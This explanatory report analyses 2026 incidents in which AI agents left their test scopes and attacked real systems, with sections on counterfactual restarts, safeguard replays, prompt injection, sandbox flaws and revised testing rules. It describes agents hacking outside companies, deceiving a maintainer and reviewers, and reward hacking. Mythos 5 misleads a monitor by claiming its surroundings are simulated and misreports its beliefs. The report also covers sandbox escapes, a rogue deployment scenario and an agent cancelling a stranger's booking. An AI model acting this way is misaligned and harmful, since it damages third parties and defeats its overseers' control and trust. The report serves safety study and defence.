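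Anthropic has more direct evidence that models can learn when to stop. It had prepared training tasks in which a legitimate obstacle made success impossible, and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few of these tasks and another without them, and released the version without them because employees found it much more usable. In a later experiment, Anthropic went back to a midpoint in the model's training and continued with a wider set of these tasks. The resulting model had a median score of 2 on a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4 for the released model. Anthropic now considers it a mistake to have left the tasks out.

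However, it did not find a single cause of Mythos 5's behaviour. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. In one episode, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card. The websites in those episodes really were simulated, and the behaviour became rarer as training went on, which suggests that training didn't consistently reward it. But a model that has spent most of its training in simulations may still tend to assume it is in one.

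### Restarting the models with different evidence

To find out what the models were responding to, Anthropic restarted them partway through transcripts of its own incidents. Staff cut a transcript at a chosen action, edited what the model would read, and let it continue, repeating this many times. An AI grader counted how often the model still took that action, and staff compared the count with the one from restarts of the unedited transcript. When a restart ran for several steps, another Claude model simulated the replies of the computers under attack.

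This method's main advantage is that it doesn't rely on a model's account of itself. But a restarted model inherits everything the original had already done, including its misbehaviour, and the invented replies may be unrealistic. Anthropic trusts the differences between conditions more than the absolute rates, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient should affect both conditions.

| Model | What staff changed | What the model did |
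|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to the malicious package | Added hints that the internet was real | Went ahead about 45% of the time, with or without the hints |
| Mythos 5, at the same stage | Added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet | Never used the original route, but looked for a simulated one in 22% of restarts |
| Mythos 5, near harmful actions | Added a reminder of which systems were in scope | Stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came last, 40% if it came three turns earlier |
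| Opus 4.7 | Added a registration record showing a long-established business | Engaged the real site in 67% of restarts, against 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice on the site that access was not permitted | Engaged it in 23% of restarts, almost always only to read |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a note from the operator prohibiting access | Never engaged it |
| Internal model, on seeing a real company's name | Nothing | Stopped within ten actions 5.5% of the time |
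| Internal model, at the same point | Replaced the name with an invented one | Never stopped |
| Internal model, at the same point | Wrote into its reasoning that the company was real | Always stopped |

Opus 4.7 kept going mostly because it didn't check whether it had permission, rather than because it was confused about what was real. When staff interrupted it with questions, it called the company real in 89% of its answers, but in 75% it also said it had permission to access the system. More proof that the company existed therefore didn't change its behaviour, but signs that it lacked permission mostly stopped it. When asked exactly who had given permission, it conceded every time that nobody had. It could work out the right answer, yet in reruns of key moments it raised the question unprompted only 1.5% of the time.

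The restarts suggest that the internal model stopped by luck in the real incident. It had stopped after recognising a company's name, which looked reassuring in Anthropic's first report. If the model had a fresh 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about an even chance of stopping within the next 120 ($1 - 0.945^{12} \approx 0.49$). If the same reasoning led it to continue at each decision, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

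This model's weakness was in how it interpreted the evidence. While debating whether the internet was real, it judged 31% of the things it saw to be signs of a real system. When staff showed a separate copy the same items one at a time, the copy said this of 66%. Staff also replayed the debate, and in 75% of the replays the model wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation.

### What Mythos 5 believed

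The gap was much wider for Mythos 5. Separate copies of the model judged that 79% of what it had seen came from real systems, but it clearly said so in its own reasoning in only 1% of cases. Soon after it committed to uploading the package, it admitted possible real-world effects in up to 88% of its answers when asked. That figure had fallen to 15% by about action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package. Over the same period, the model had collected more evidence that the internet was real.

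In one exchange, staff asked the model for the probability that its target was real, and it answered 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead despite that risk, it lowered the figure to between 1% and 2%, although only the question had changed. Across many such exchanges, it withdrew its earlier admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time. It admitted possible harm 27% of the time when staff described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read, compared with 13% otherwise.

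The restarts only partly support one defence of the model, which is that a few realistic details prove little because designers of hacking exercises do build elaborate imitations. With hints added, the share of restarts in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead just as often. If it had simply been mistaken, it should have become more careful as its doubts grew. But it didn't ignore the explicit statement, as it should have if it cared nothing about real victims. It seems to have disregarded harm that was possible but not certain, which is roughly what people mean by recklessness.

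The model obeyed a scope reminder far less often after only three more turns of its own activity. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two models it studied closely, and suspects that what a model has just been doing also makes it more likely to continue.

Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 19% of the 234 steps where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the translation contained a sign that the surroundings were real. These translations can include fabricated details, so Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence that the model had doubts it didn't write down.

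In the British case, AISI could not say when its agent understood that it was acting on real people, and described the evidence as mixed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) revisited the case in October. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that Anthropic considered the model's behaviour severe. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, quotes the agent's reply to a real maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair". The lies alone don't show what the agent believed, because deceiving a reviewer would have been just as useful if the reviewer were a character in the exercise.

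### The replication and its limits

Restarts cover only a few moments in a few transcripts, so Anthropic built a hacking exercise to compare models from the beginning of a task. The exercise had no solution inside the permitted scope and a realistic but simulated internet outside it. An AI auditor ran the scenario. Staff counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into an outsider's system.

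Mythos 5 did at least one of these things in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. Several older models did better than the two new ones. Opus 4.7, for example, took severely harmful action in 22% of runs. Mythos 5 therefore looks more like an outlier than part of a steady improvement.

Anthropic warns against reading these figures as rates for ordinary use. The auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often real work involves an impossible task with unclear limits. The replication was also a simulation, and every model that took severely harmful action had correctly written that its surroundings were fake in some way. Sometimes Mythos 5 accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people were bots.

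The experiment therefore can't show what these models would do to targets they accepted as real. Mythos 5 also called its surroundings simulated while it was attacking real companies, so even a model that avoids harming people it knows are real could still harm them if it thinks they are simulated.

A separate set of simulated tasks covered ordinary programming and data work that a model could finish only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross the sandbox boundary in 59% of runs and the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 70%, while Opus 5 did so in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Some models will therefore try to cross a boundary even when they have no instructions to hack anything.

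### What OpenAI's agents wrote

Belief in a simulation plays little part in METR's account of the Hugging Face attack. The agents' instructions made clear that they should use only the assigned flaw. METR checked between 10 and 30 transcripts and found that agents often wrote that they knew they were overstepping. It found no agent that decided the attack was an intended part of the task. One agent acknowledged that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

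METR had AI agents classify the written reasons of 100 agents that joined during the hour with the most joins. Of these, 97 showed interest in how the scoring worked, 89 in finding solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 66 in getting shared infrastructure or credentials, while 21 mentioned helping other agents. METR had no time to check these classifications in detail.

The agents' interest in scoring came from a mistaken belief. Within hours of setting up the main board, agents had worked out the formula behind the hidden strings and could have earned a perfect score by submitting them. But after reading the paper on ExploitGym, they expected a second check of their transcripts that would reject strings found the wrong way. OpenAI wasn't using such a check, but the agents attacked Hugging Face largely to look for clues about how to fool one.

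This makes the reward-hacking explanation more specific, because agents that merely repeated tricks that had worked in training would probably have submitted the string. These agents reasoned about what would earn a pass and planned around it, although past rewards may have taught them to do that too.

Some agents went beyond trading favours and ran risky experiments for the group, knowing they would gain nothing themselves. One called this "altruistic". OpenAI's training in cooperation is a plausible source of this behaviour. METR adds that agents may have treated requests on the board as instructions, in which case some of the apparent altruism was obedience.

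Ethical objections rarely changed what the agents did. One agent refused to join the attack. Another proposed emailing the researcher who owned a private dataset, and a second agent vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person. The second agent did not object to breaking into Hugging Face, and had itself found the exposed credentials and the first way into the company's servers. METR scanned all its transcripts and found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them tried.

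Models can leave things out of their written reasoning, so a model that stated no concern may still have had one. The admissions are better evidence, because the agents had no obvious reason to invent them.

### Operational failure or misalignment

Some security specialists agreed with Anthropic's July report that its incidents were closer to an operational failure. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos responded the next day in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*. He pointed out that the models had used weak passwords, exposed pages and reused credentials, and argued that the controls that stop a human intruder also stop an agent. Permission to attack one target doesn't limit where a model goes, so testers should assume it can reach the whole internet until they have shown that their controls prevent it.

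Willison was surprised that AISI had placed no network restrictions on its agents. Since the developers' cyber classifiers were also off, he found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising". After reading the prompt AISI published, Schneier concluded that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking them, like a genie granting a badly worded wish.

The loophole reading fits Opus 4.7, whose instructions set no limits on where it could look. It fits AISI's agents less well because, although their prompt left internet use open, it named the networks they could attack, and a volunteer's GitHub project was not among them. It fits OpenAI's agents worst, since they had a clear rule and wrote that they were breaking it.

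When Anthropic withdrew its July description in September, it still held that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but argued that Claude "should behave appropriately when other layers fail". The revision is more credible because it is unflattering to Anthropic, which had released two of the three models it studied closely. The finding that newer models behave better is more favourable to the company and rests on simulations that Anthropic designed and ran.

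The reruns also weaken one of McKerchar's observations. He was encouraged that the more advanced models seemed to react better to signs that the situation was real, but he based this on single runs, in which the oldest model continued its attack and the newest stopped. In the reruns, the newest model nearly always continued, and Mythos 5, which is more capable than Opus 4.7, was the most worrying of the three.

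Faulty containment and bad conduct were both necessary for the harm, so evidence for one is not evidence against the other. A firewall protects only the environment around it, whereas a model's habits go with it into products that are meant to have internet access. Better conduct is hard to verify, since Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal problems this severe. That supports AISI's position that containment should not depend on a model choosing not to test its boundaries.

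### Instrumental goals

Some of the 2026 behaviour matches Omohundro's and Bostrom's prediction that systems with very different goals would seek resources and access. Agents with hundreds of different tasks collected credentials, took over machines and looked for ways to reach the internet, and some wrote that general abilities would help the whole group. They did this for a test score, which supports the modest version of the argument, that a temporary task gives a system enough reason to get around a blocked connection.

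The evidence for lasting drives is much weaker. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its incidents. Two of its models gave up, or tried to, when they thought they were allowed to. One was the early version of Opus 4.6, which kept trying to abandon its task. Some OpenAI agents agreed to experiments that other agents warned could mean "permadeath" for their runs. A drive for self-preservation should have made them refuse, unless they valued the group's success above their own.

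The theory explains why access is useful, but whether a model breaks rules to get it also seems to depend heavily on its training. In Anthropic's simulated Hugging Face scenario, breaking in was equally useful to every model, because there was no other way to get the hidden string, but only the model trained to reward-hack did it.

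## What has been observed in products in use

Anthropic believes the behaviour in its four incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Part of the evidence comes from running the incident records through the safeguards that customers get. The rest has to come from products in use, which outsiders can examine much less closely than tests.

### What changes when a model is released

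The agents in the 2026 incidents ran without the developers' cyber classifiers, and nobody approved their commands one by one. OpenAI's agents also lacked its products' system prompts, the standing instructions a developer adds before the user's request. Some of them could reason for far longer than OpenAI's products allow. Most of the agents in the incidents had been told to break into something, whereas most customers want a bug fixed or a report written.

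Other conditions are much the same in products. Coding agents install packages, use stored credentials and run overnight. Users give vague instructions and set tasks that turn out to be impossible, as in OpenAI's spreadsheet task in May, where a link needed a login.

Several of the test agents had to find a way onto the internet and then obtain somebody's credentials. A coding agent on a user's computer often starts with internet access and credentials, so it can do damage without any hacking skill.

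Approval steps help less than they seem to. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. Stepping in only when something looks wrong may be sensible, but the user has to notice the problem in time.

The safeguards that apply also depend on how the customer uses the model. Auto mode is a feature of Claude Code, so a customer who runs Claude in another harness doesn't get it.

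### Running the incidents through released safeguards

In July Anthropic said that its usual guardrails would have blocked its models' behaviour, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In September Anthropic published a test of that claim on the first three incidents it had found.

| Safeguard | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Internal research model |
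|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Auto mode | Denied 55% of actions | Denied 66% of actions | Denied 7% of actions |
| Monitor that reads transcripts afterwards | Flagged about half of the actions during the attack | Flagged about 1% of actions, so probably missed the incident | Flagged the incident, but only because the model wrote about the harm |

The cyber classifiers did best. Anthropic tested the classifiers for three released models, and each triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, before the instructions ended. Anthropic thinks they probably triggered because the instructions described an offensive hacking exercise. The result shows that an ordinary customer could not have run the exercise, but it is little evidence of how the classifiers would respond to an agent that starts with a harmless request.

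Anthropic therefore also scored the models' actions without the instructions. Each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in every transcript, including many before the model got online, and a single flagged turn can end a session. If each turn had an independent 40% chance of being flagged, a model would get through ten turns without being flagged about 0.6% of the time ($0.6^{10}$). This is strong evidence about hacking, but it doesn't cover an agent that oversteps by filling in a web form or sending an email, since neither looks like an attack.

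Auto mode is meant to block actions that the user wouldn't want, so it is closer to what an ordinary customer needs. Anthropic expects it would have stopped the Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 attacks, but would not reliably have stopped the third, by an internal model. That model's run looked a lot like a normal capture-the-flag task, and Anthropic had told the classifier not to block the activities those tasks are meant to involve.

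Claude Code's limit of three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in total, might not have brought in the user quickly. If auto mode had blocked 7% of actions at random, the chance that a given three consecutive actions would all be blocked would have been about 1 in 3,000, and the twentieth block would have come after about 285 actions on average.

A recorded transcript also can't show what a model would have done after a block, so Anthropic restarted the models from some of the blocked actions. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company and went back to looking around. The internal model rarely tried to continue. Mythos 5 often tried similar actions and was blocked again. Because Mythos 5 made only simple changes to its actions, Anthropic thinks auto mode would have kept blocking it, but Anthropic didn't run enough restarts to estimate how often the model would have got through.

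The third safeguard is a monitor that reads transcripts after the event, so it can raise an alarm but can't prevent anything. Mythos 5's written reasoning misled the monitor. In the internal model's case, only the reasoning revealed the incident, and the monitor flagged none of the commands or their results. Hiding the reasoning from the monitor would therefore have helped with the Mythos 5 incident but prevented it from detecting the internal model's.

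### OpenAI's equivalent claim

OpenAI also says its production safeguards would have recognised the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. Its customer-facing filters flagged the ExploitGym work, which is consistent with what Wang and colleagues saw when they turned those filters on for GPT-5.5.

OpenAI also built a new test of how often a model compromises systems outside the scope of an ExploitGym task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1% of its original level when the model ran with the harness and system prompt of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Elsewhere, the same report attributes a drop of more than a hundredfold to the ChatGPT harness and system prompt, so it is unclear whether OpenAI tested Codex, ChatGPT or both.

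The baseline was the short, generic system prompts that OpenAI uses for research models. Many developers who build their own agents probably write similar prompts. If so, the improvement is specific to OpenAI's own products, and a customer who uses the same model in another harness can't rely on it.

OpenAI also tested auto-review, the optional reviewer in Codex, and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tried. In the product, however, auto-review checks only actions that need extra permission, and the agents in the incident built their message board over a connection they were allowed to use. If OpenAI had it check every action in the records, the result overstates how well the feature would work in use.

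Both companies tested their own safeguards, chose which records to use and already knew what had gone wrong. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack did not cover OpenAI's safeguards. METR staff reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report, but *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes that review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's document. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it removed nothing.

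A larger Anthropic study, Siren, followed in November. *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails* (Cross, 2026) reports that it covered more than 1,700 scenarios in 26 sandbox environments. Without the usual product safeguards, Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models reached outside their sandbox in 21% to 32% of cases, but misused what they found in only 0.6% to 1.6%. The misuse rate was 25.8% for Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1.

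The trend is encouraging, but Mythos 5.1 had made no attempt to cross a sandbox boundary in Anthropic's September simulations of ordinary programming work. The results evidently depend heavily on the scenarios, so it is hard to predict from either study how often a customer's agent would try to cross such a boundary.

### How an outsider redirects an agent

In the cases described so far, the agent went too far while pursuing its own task. Prompt injection lets an outsider supply a different task. It works because a language model receives the user's request and the material it reads as one body of text. Developers train models to treat the two differently, but the software doesn't guarantee that they will.

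Suppose a user asks an agent with access to their email account to summarise the week's messages. One message contains an instruction, hidden from human readers, to forward the latest invoices to another address.

1. The agent opens the message because the user asked it to read the week's mail.
2. The hidden line becomes part of the text from which the model decides what to do next.
3. If the model obeys, it writes a tool call that forwards the invoices.
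4. The email service checks the credential, finds that it is valid and sends them.

Every technical permission in this sequence is valid. The user allowed the agent to read and send mail, and the request appears to come from the service's own customer. The user never approved this use of the connection, but the credential and network address don't show that.

Models have become quite good at resisting planted instructions. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5% to 6% of the time when the attacker could make 100 attempts and adapt them. But an attacker can also reach many agents with one attempt. If 10,000 agents read a page with a planted instruction, a 0.1% success rate would mean about ten successes.

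Users can also pass on a harmful instruction unknowingly. In February 2026, in an internal security exercise, an Anthropic researcher sent an employee what looked like an ordinary request to run a prompt in Claude Code. The prompt's setup steps included reading the employee's cloud credentials and sending them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs.

Anthropic's defences in the model look for actions that don't fit what the user wants, but here the user had apparently asked for the action. Anthropic believed a human contractor given the same script would have done it too, so the only reliable defences were to block the outgoing connection and keep the credentials out of reach. When staff shared the prompt on Slack, somebody pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack too. They added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

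Researchers keep finding products that are open to such attacks. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counted four teams that broke AI agents in different ways within ten days in July 2026. The targets included Claude for Chrome. One attack poisoned an agent's memory, the notes it keeps between sessions.

### Product flaws and their repairs

Prompt injection lets an outsider control what an agent tries to do. The sandbox determines whether data then leaves, and researchers have found gaps in several sandboxes.

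Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can connect only to addresses on an allowlist. The list has to include Anthropic's API, which the product needs to work. An outside party reported that hidden instructions in a file could lead Claude to upload the user's other files through the API to an attacker's Anthropic account. The filter didn't prevent this because it checked the destination address but not which account would receive the data.

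Anthropic fixed the flaw by adding a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token. It concluded that an allowlist entry is better understood as a "capability grant" than as a safe destination, its earlier view, because the entry gives the agent every function available at that address.

ChatGPT's code sandbox blocked ordinary internet connections but still allowed name lookups, which computers use to get a website's numerical address from a directory system before connecting to it. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) showed that these lookups could carry small pieces of data out of the sandbox, including details from a user's conversation and uploaded files, and carry commands back in.

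The lookups were a covert channel to an attacker. ChatGPT didn't show its usual warnings, and when the researchers asked whether the uploaded data had been sent anywhere, it answered that it had not. Check Point suggests that the model didn't recognise the lookups as a transfer because it assumed its sandbox couldn't send anything.

OpenAI had already found the underlying problem on its own and finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw maliciously.

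When a user opens an unfamiliar project, Claude Code asks whether they trust the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three flaws that let a project's files run code before the user had answered. Anthropic fixed them by making the program wait for the answer before processing those files. A malicious project could have exploited these flaws without influencing the model, so better training of the model would not have prevented this.

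In October 2026 the security startup AIR reported that a flaw in Vercel Sandbox, a widely used product for running code in isolation, could let an agent send data to destinations that weren't on its allowlist. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) quotes AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman as saying that companies could have small versions of the Hugging Face incident with their own agents. AIR's finding shows that the route existed, but not that any agent had looked for it during ordinary work.

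### METR's collection of incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is the fullest public list of agents that overstepped. In June 2026 it contained 44 cases, not all of which involve the internet. METR included only cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention, and left out tests designed to provoke such behaviour. METR's examples of overreach include breaking out of sandboxes, getting around safeguards and using exploits to gain internet access.

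METR rated each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to hide this). Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

The collection includes cases from both tests and real use. METR found 18 in its own tests of models' abilities and took 24 from public documents. It believes most of those 24 describe real use. Two more came from companies that asked not to be named.

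Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. These numbers mostly reflect which companies publish such cases in enough detail for METR to use, so they don't show that Anthropic's models misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's, or that Google's and Meta's never do. METR also says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to notice or chose not to report.

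### Agents at work inside AI companies

METR assembled the collection for its May 2026 Frontier Risk Report, which examined how AI companies use agents in their own work. These agents are a useful middle case because they do real jobs but often have more access than a customer's agent would. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how staff used them.

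METR's *Progress Report* (2026) mainly examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR found that agents in February and March plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal one. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company made shutting it down a priority. METR expected this to change within months as models improved.

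METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits in order to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken an egregious step to gain long-term power.

The Hugging Face attack, which happened two months after the report came out, partly fits this description. OpenAI had launched the agents itself, but nobody had approved their joint project, and they were only trying to pass a test. The attack also shows that agents which can't withstand a determined investigation can still do serious harm before anyone investigates.

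A METR researcher also spent weeks at Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model to test the company's monitoring, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to beat the monitors, because the models need to reason in writing to do difficult tasks.

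METR reached that conclusion before Anthropic ran its monitor on the Mythos 5 records. Mythos 5 would not have needed to hide a plan from the monitor, because the monitor accepted the excuse Mythos 5 gave.

### Everyday tasks

In the clearest everyday case, a user who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class asked an OpenClaw agent running on Claude whether it could move them up. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this weakness by removing the person at the front of the list, which moved the user up to third place. Lu and Bengio (2026) recount the case in *AI Safety*, from a report by ABC News in Australia.

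The user hadn't told the agent to cancel anyone's reservation and immediately asked it to undo the cancellation, but it couldn't. The harm was small, but someone lost their place. In the terms used for the test incidents, this was a misused permission, because the agent was allowed to use the booking system but not to cancel a stranger's reservation.

The case resembles the test incidents in some ways. The agent found a technical weakness that would help it reach its goal and tested it on a real person's booking. Lu and Bengio compare this with the AISI agent that attacked an unrelated project to get closer to its target. The gym's software was also at fault for accepting the cancellation, just as weak passwords had helped Anthropic's models.

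Few of the safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI tested would clearly have helped. A cyber classifier would probably not have flagged the action, because the request was innocent and cancelling a booking doesn't look like a cyberattack. Auto mode might have blocked it, but that is a feature of Claude Code, and the agent was running in OpenClaw. Requiring the agent to ask before changing anything would probably have worked, provided the user read the question.

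Other reports describe agents that damaged their own users' property. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent system users* lists a July 2026 report by the investor Matt Shumer that his GPT-5.6 Sol agent in Codex deleted most of his home directory when it was supposed to clean up some files. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites a 2024 case in which an agent with remote access to a user's machine made changes that left the machine unusable.

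Shumer described the deletion as an accident, and in neither case did the agent have to look for a way around a restriction. The two cases are better evidence that agents make damaging mistakes with the access they have than that they try to get more. The gym case is stronger evidence of overreach, but it is a single incident, known mainly through press coverage, so it can't show how common such behaviour is.

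### Why a lack of reports is weak evidence

There seems to be no public report of a released product, with its normal safeguards on, attacking another company on its own initiative the way OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. How reassuring this is depends on how likely somebody was to notice such a case and make it public.

If each case has an independent chance $r$ of being both noticed and published, the chance of seeing no reports after $N$ cases is $(1-r)^N$. With $r$ at 1%, that chance is about 37% after 100 cases and about 5% after 300. With $r$ at 50%, it is about 3% after only five cases.

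For small cases, $r$ is probably low. When hidden instructions make an agent send data through a permitted service, the log records a successful, authorised request. Anthropic warns that this leaves no sign to find afterwards, so it prefers to inspect material before the model reads it. Asking the agent may not help either, as ChatGPT's answer to the Check Point researchers showed.

Good isolation can make an AI system harder to monitor. Companies install security software to detect suspicious programs on employees' computers, but that software can't inspect the virtual machine where Cowork runs code. Administrators can retrieve Cowork's event logs later, but Anthropic admits that this is not the same as live monitoring.

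People who notice a problem may not report it. A user may mistake it for a bug, or be embarrassed to have let an agent run unattended. A company has to consider its customers' reactions and the legal risk. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that AI companies keep systematic records of such incidents, which would at least make them less likely to go uncounted.

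Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, consider current incident monitoring ineffective at finding real cases of scheming. They define scheming as an AI system covertly pursuing goals its users don't share. They propose searching already public material, which could reveal cases that no company has reported. But users can post only about what they have seen, and they are more likely to post surprising stories than dull ones, so a count of such posts would be a poor estimate of how often agents overstep.

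Developers could get better evidence from their own records, which include sessions whose users noticed nothing. Anthropic did this in its study of Claude Code sessions, but examined only sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. A random sample of all sessions would show how often serious cases occur, but it would have to be large. If one session in 100,000 contained a serious case, a sample of 10,000 would contain none about 90% of the time.

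The lack of reports is stronger evidence that large attacks haven't happened than that small ones haven't. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems before it knew who was responsible, and a product that did similar damage to many companies would probably attract attention. A single agent that copies a few files or uses a stranger's password might go unnoticed.

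## What developers, evaluators and governments have changed

Within weeks of the incidents, OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute announced changes to how they test models. Governments have moved more slowly, partly because lawmakers wrote many AI rules for released products, and the agents in these incidents were being tested or trained.

### New rules for test environments

OpenAI published its changes on 26 August 2026 in its technical report on the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) appeared five days later, and AISI listed its plans in its incident report.

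| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound traffic | No direct or indirect internet access for high-risk work, except through a service that stores web pages | None by default in hacking tests, except to the model itself | Finer network controls, and staff must justify internet access |
| Credentials | No shared package-service credential for new runs | Keys for the model stay outside the sandbox | No change listed |
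| Isolation | Virtual machines with two separate layers of network controls | Stronger isolation for high-risk tests, which models then try to break | Limits that suit each test |
| Live monitoring | Monitors that read the model's reasoning and can page staff at any hour | A classifier that blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person | Monitors that can flag or block actions |
| Broken tasks | Training that rewards models for identifying them | Testers must confirm that a solution exists | Extra checks that the intended solution works |
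| Outside testers | No change listed | Testers must commit to written practices | AISI is itself an outside tester |

A default block on outbound traffic would have prevented the incidents in which somebody left a connection open by mistake. Anthropic had already put one on its own computing clusters during a security drive that began in April, but had overlooked evaluations, especially those at outside firms. Testers must now verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is offline, which addresses the mistake behind Anthropic's own incidents.

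Anthropic also searched transcripts of its recent internal tests and found no case in which a model had broken out of its sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources. Models had taken advantage of various configuration mistakes but hadn't compromised any outside system. This is mildly reassuring about the old sandboxes, but it isn't evidence that the new measures work, because Anthropic introduced those during the pause in testing that followed the incidents.

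Blocking internet access by default would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, because they got out through a package service that the block permitted. OpenAI now bars high-risk work from using indirect routes too. At most, such work can use a service that provides stored web pages. In May, agents had used a filtered web service to send write requests to Hugging Face. A service that provides stored pages can't pass on such requests, as long as it never contacts the live site.

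Withdrawing the shared credential fixed a weakness but did little on its own, since agents were online again about two days after the July repair. The rebuilt service let them create folders without logging in and issued anonymous tokens valid for a year. The agents' first attempts to gain administrator rights after that failed, so the repair did make this step harder. But on 13 July they obtained the service's signing key and forged administrator credentials.

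Stronger isolation has a similar limit. On 9 July agents took control of the virtual machine around their sandbox, so OpenAI's second layer of network controls has to hold even when the first fails. If each layer failed in 5% of attempts and the failures were independent, both would fail in 0.25% ($0.05^2$). A service that both layers trust would make their failures less independent, and OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing such services.

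Anthropic asks testers to look for weaknesses before an evaluation by having the model attack its own sandbox, ideally with that sandbox inside a second one. The model must stop and report if it gets out. Anthropic recommends many attempts, because an evaluation can involve thousands of runs. If a model fails to escape in 100 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be about 3% ($0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$). At that rate, a model that tried to escape in each of 1,000 runs would succeed about 30 times.

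### Monitoring, solvable tasks and clearer limits

OpenAI and AISI both discovered their incidents through general security tools, days after the agents first overstepped. OpenAI now requires monitors that read the model's reasoning whenever it trains or evaluates a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with tools. It expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rule would have required the responders of 27 June to pause the run, because the alert was plainly real.

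OpenAI's replay of the July attack is evidence that these monitors work, although OpenAI had improved them with hindsight. Anthropic gave no detection rate for its classifier, but the classifier has the advantage of acting before the harness runs a command, so a harmful message it catches would never leave the sandbox. It is unclear whether a model could mislead the classifier by writing that the environment is simulated, as Mythos 5 did with an earlier monitor.

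A model that loses reward whenever a monitor catches it during training may learn to evade the monitor. Anthropic says it modified the training version of its classifier to avoid encouraging this, but doesn't explain how. Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

The evidence is better for giving models an acceptable way to stop. In Anthropic's rerun of one incident, a model that could end a broken task without penalty did so every time. Checking in advance that a task can be solved is harder. Testers can check a purpose-built exercise by solving it themselves, but nobody knows how many of ExploitGym's 198 unsolved tasks are impossible. For those tasks, OpenAI's approach of rewarding models for correctly identifying a broken task is more practical.

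Checks can also fail. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks. It found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use.

Anthropic also tells testers to state what is in scope, and to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the sandbox turns out to be online, the instruction still applies, but the statement is false and may lead the model to conclude that the internet it sees is fake. The advice is consistent with the reruns in which Opus 4.7 always followed an operator's note prohibiting access. The clearer wording would probably have had less effect on OpenAI's agents, which knew they were breaking a rule.

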